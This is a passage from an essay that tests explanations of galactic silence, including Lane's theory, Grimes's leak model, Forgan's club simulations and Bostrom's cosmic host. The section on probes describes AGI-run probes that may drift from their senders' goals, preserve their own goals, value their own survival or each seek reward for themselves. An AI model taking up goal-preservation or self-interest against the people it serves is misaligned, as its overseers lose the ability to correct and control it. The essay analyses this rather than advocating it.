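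Enforcement also helps. If a police force stops 95% of attempted transmissions, each faction's chance of breaking silence in a century falls from 1% to 0.05%. The chance that all factions stay silent for a century is then 95% with 100 factions and 78% with 500. Over 10,000 years, however, the chance for 100 factions is again below 1%, unless the police improve or the factions lose interest.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, worked out a similar problem for human secrets. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, the chance that it gets out within t years is:

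L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p, the yearly chance that any one person leaks a secret, from three exposed secrets and used the lowest result, about 4 in a million, from the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 34% chance of getting out within a century and a 98% chance within a thousand years. Grimes studied only secrets that got out, so people may be better at keeping secrets than the estimate implies. We also can't infer a rate for extraterrestrials from it. But if the chance of a leak never falls to zero or close to it, a leak will eventually happen, and Lane thinks some civilizations may last more than a billion years.

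Lane cites Grimes against the zoo hypothesis, the idea that other civilizations have agreed to leave Earth alone and watch it like a nature reserve. He asks whether all those civilizations would follow the same rules. The same question applies to factions within a single civilization.

Lane has a partial answer, because his theory doesn't require perfect concealment. He says that spies make mistakes, and that a watcher might sometimes show itself on purpose to test a planet's defences. His theory is consistent with a few brief sightings that most people disbelieve, but not with a faction deliberately broadcasting to Earth for a hundred years.

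### The monocultural fallacy

Astronomers met this problem when they tried to explain why no one seems to have colonized the galaxy. In 1975 Michael Hart considered the suggestion that extraterrestrials aren't interested in space travel. That might explain why the inhabitants of one planet didn't come to Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might feel differently. The explanation would also have to hold for every other civilization at every time since it became capable of space travel.

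Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking an explanation that could be true of one culture and applying it without exception to every culture of every species. A theorist could defend such an explanation by saying that it has to cover only the very few civilizations that have ever existed, but that concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

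Wright and colleagues also consider it a fallacy to treat a species as a single culture. Before the fifteenth century, Europeans as a whole had little inclination to cross the Atlantic, but small groups twice crossed it and settled on the other side. Communication and sometimes force hold cultures together, and both become harder to use over long distances. They write that an interstellar Napoleon could not hope to control colonies farther away than light can travel in his lifetime. They therefore expect a species spread over many stars to form a "supercivilization", many separate civilizations that resemble one another only because they share an origin.

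Colonization then needs only one willing group at a time. They calculate that even ships no faster than today's space probes would fill the galaxy in at most a billion years, if each colony launched one ship every 10,000 years for any reason. The galaxy is about ten times as old as that. So if spacefaring civilizations are common and usually divided, it is surprising that we see no colonies. Lane's explanation, the fear of hostile colonies, works only if every group with a ship shares that fear.

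The word "fallacy" is too strong when something affects every culture alike. No culture can break the laws of physics, and a well-known danger might keep many of them quiet. Lane's theory also avoids the version of the fallacy about different species, since one civilization of silent hunters is enough to endanger the rest. But the hunters themselves have to stay silent, so the problem remains within one species.

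### Probes far from home

Lane expects distant colonies to drift apart and fear one another, but he also expects a galaxy full of probes to follow one policy for millions of years. An artificial general intelligence could run each probe, or the probe could grow a biological operator on arrival. Either would be a rational agent in Lane's sense, with its own reasons to survive and acquire resources, so a civilization that feared its colonies would have reason to fear its probes too.

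The best reply is that machines can copy themselves much more accurately than living things can. One probe would become about 260,000 after 18 rounds of doubling. If each new copy had a one-in-a-million chance of an undetected change in its goals, there would be a 77% chance that all of them kept the original goals. At one in a hundred million, the chance would be 99.7%. The probes would also have a reason to check their copies. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal-preservation among the common instrumental goals, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future versions want the same thing.

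This reply makes probes a better case for unity than colonies, but it leaves several difficulties.

**Identical goals can conflict.** Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers machines that all want "high reward". Each wants the reward for itself, so another machine with the same preference may be of no use to it. Probes with identical programs would also have competing interests if each valued its own survival for its own sake. To avoid this, the designers would have to give them a goal that didn't depend on which probe was pursuing it.

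**Machines that start with the same program can reach different conclusions.** A probe that has watched a peaceful planet may estimate the danger from strangers very differently from one that has survived an attack. The two probes could then act like the armed factions whose errors led to an attack.

**The home civilization may change.** At one hundredth of the speed of light, probes would take about 5 million years to travel the 50,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy to its edge. If each copy kept the original goals perfectly, the probes might still be serving a government that had long since disappeared. More faithful copying could therefore leave the probes' goals further from those of the civilization that sent them.

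**A probe that never changes becomes outdated.** Wright and colleagues discuss self-copying probes sent to destroy all life in the galaxy. By the time the probes reached the far side, their targets might have had millions of years to improve their defences. Probes that could learn and adapt might still succeed, but a probe that can redesign itself has more opportunities to change its goals.

Signal delay makes any of this hard to correct, since a probe at the galaxy's edge would wait 100,000 years for an answer from the centre. Bargains between distant probes would also be awkward, because the two sides could not act simultaneously. Sandberg raises this difficulty in a talk summarized in Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*. Lane deals with the delay by letting the probe near each planet decide when to strike.

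That is sensible engineering, and it suggests a more modest version of his theory. Predicting what will happen on Earth may require only the nearby agent to be unified, not the whole civilization. One machine with a fixed task is more likely to act as a single actor than a civilization of billions. But the prediction then depends on the probe's goals, and the civilization's interest in survival is evidence of those goals only if the probe still serves the civilization. If signals or ships could effectively travel faster than light, which Lane thinks may be possible, the centre might keep control. Wright and colleagues agree that their argument against a single galactic culture would fail in that case.

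### Clubs and cliques

The zoo hypothesis requires even more agreement than Lane's theory, because different species have to follow the same ban on contact. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, used a computer model to estimate how easily species could come to share such a rule. He notes that a single message or spacecraft would break it.

The model places civilizations at random in a ring of the galaxy, between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre, and gives each a time of origin and a lifespan. The first civilization starts a group. A later one joins if a signal from the first could have reached it before it arose, and if both last long enough to communicate. Otherwise it has time to develop its own customs and may start another group. For example, a civilization 40,000 light years from the first will have heard nothing if it arises 30,000 years later,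 but it can develop under the first one's influence if it arises 50,000 years later.

When civilizations typically lasted 100,000 years, there was usually more than one group. Even in the most favourable case, with over 1,000 civilizations that mostly arose within a few million years of one another, there were about three groups on average. When civilizations arose over hundreds of millions of years, nearly every one was alone unless the model contained more than 300, because most had died out before the next appeared.

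With 500 civilizations, a single club could form only if their average lifespan exceeded about 250,000 years. The paper's conclusions give a figure of more than a million years and its abstract gives several million, so the exact threshold is unreliable. One very old civilization wasn't enough to unite the galaxy, because distant groups could still form before they heard from it. Forgan had argued similarly in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) that a dominant culture would have to pass from one civilization to the next without a break.

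These results probably overstate how much civilizations would agree. The model counts civilizations as one group if the first could have influenced the others, but influence doesn't guarantee agreement. The model also treats each civilization as a unit, so it misses any faction that rejects its own civilization's treaty. On the other hand, it leaves out later negotiation between groups that start separately, which could increase agreement. Forgan thinks that if a single rule covers the galaxy, somebody probably imposed it through politics or force, perhaps against the wishes of many members.

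### From the galaxy to the cosmos

Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. Its members might be advanced civilizations, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He doesn't assume that they are unified. The possibilities range from members who work against each other or fail to coordinate at all, through members who pursue independent aims that don't conflict, to members who are fully unified.

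He describes several ways in which they might become more cohesive:

- They might converge on similar values as they develop, for example because they all take advice from advanced AI and can redesign themselves.
- Members that meet could develop norms much as people and countries do.
- Members that never meet might still coordinate if each can predict how the others choose. A civilization might refrain from some action because it expects others to reason in the same way and show the same restraint.

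Bostrom says that the absence of such convergence on Earth so far is not strong evidence against it, because technology will change the conditions. That is fair, but there is not much evidence for it either. Members of a group with excellent advisers might also still disagree about what they want the advice for.

Coordination without contact demands the most of the members, because they have to reason similarly enough for one to learn about the others by examining itself. Evolution on Earth has produced many creatures that cope very well with their surroundings without reasoning like that, and it may have done the same elsewhere. If a member is also divided, the others have to predict its internal politics, where a lot can depend on the order of the votes, as it did for the three factions that voted on contact.

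It is also unclear which civilizations would take part. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that some might sleep until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. A civilization that woke after the others had agreed on norms would have had no say in them and might not accept them.

Bostrom adds that members in conflict might still favour a common norm, just as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. But he says the norm would need strong enough backing. If one member could easily impose a rule on all the others, they might obey it only where that member could see them. A ban on attacking young civilizations would then protect only those the enforcing member could see, and elsewhere a single member, or a faction within one, could ignore it.
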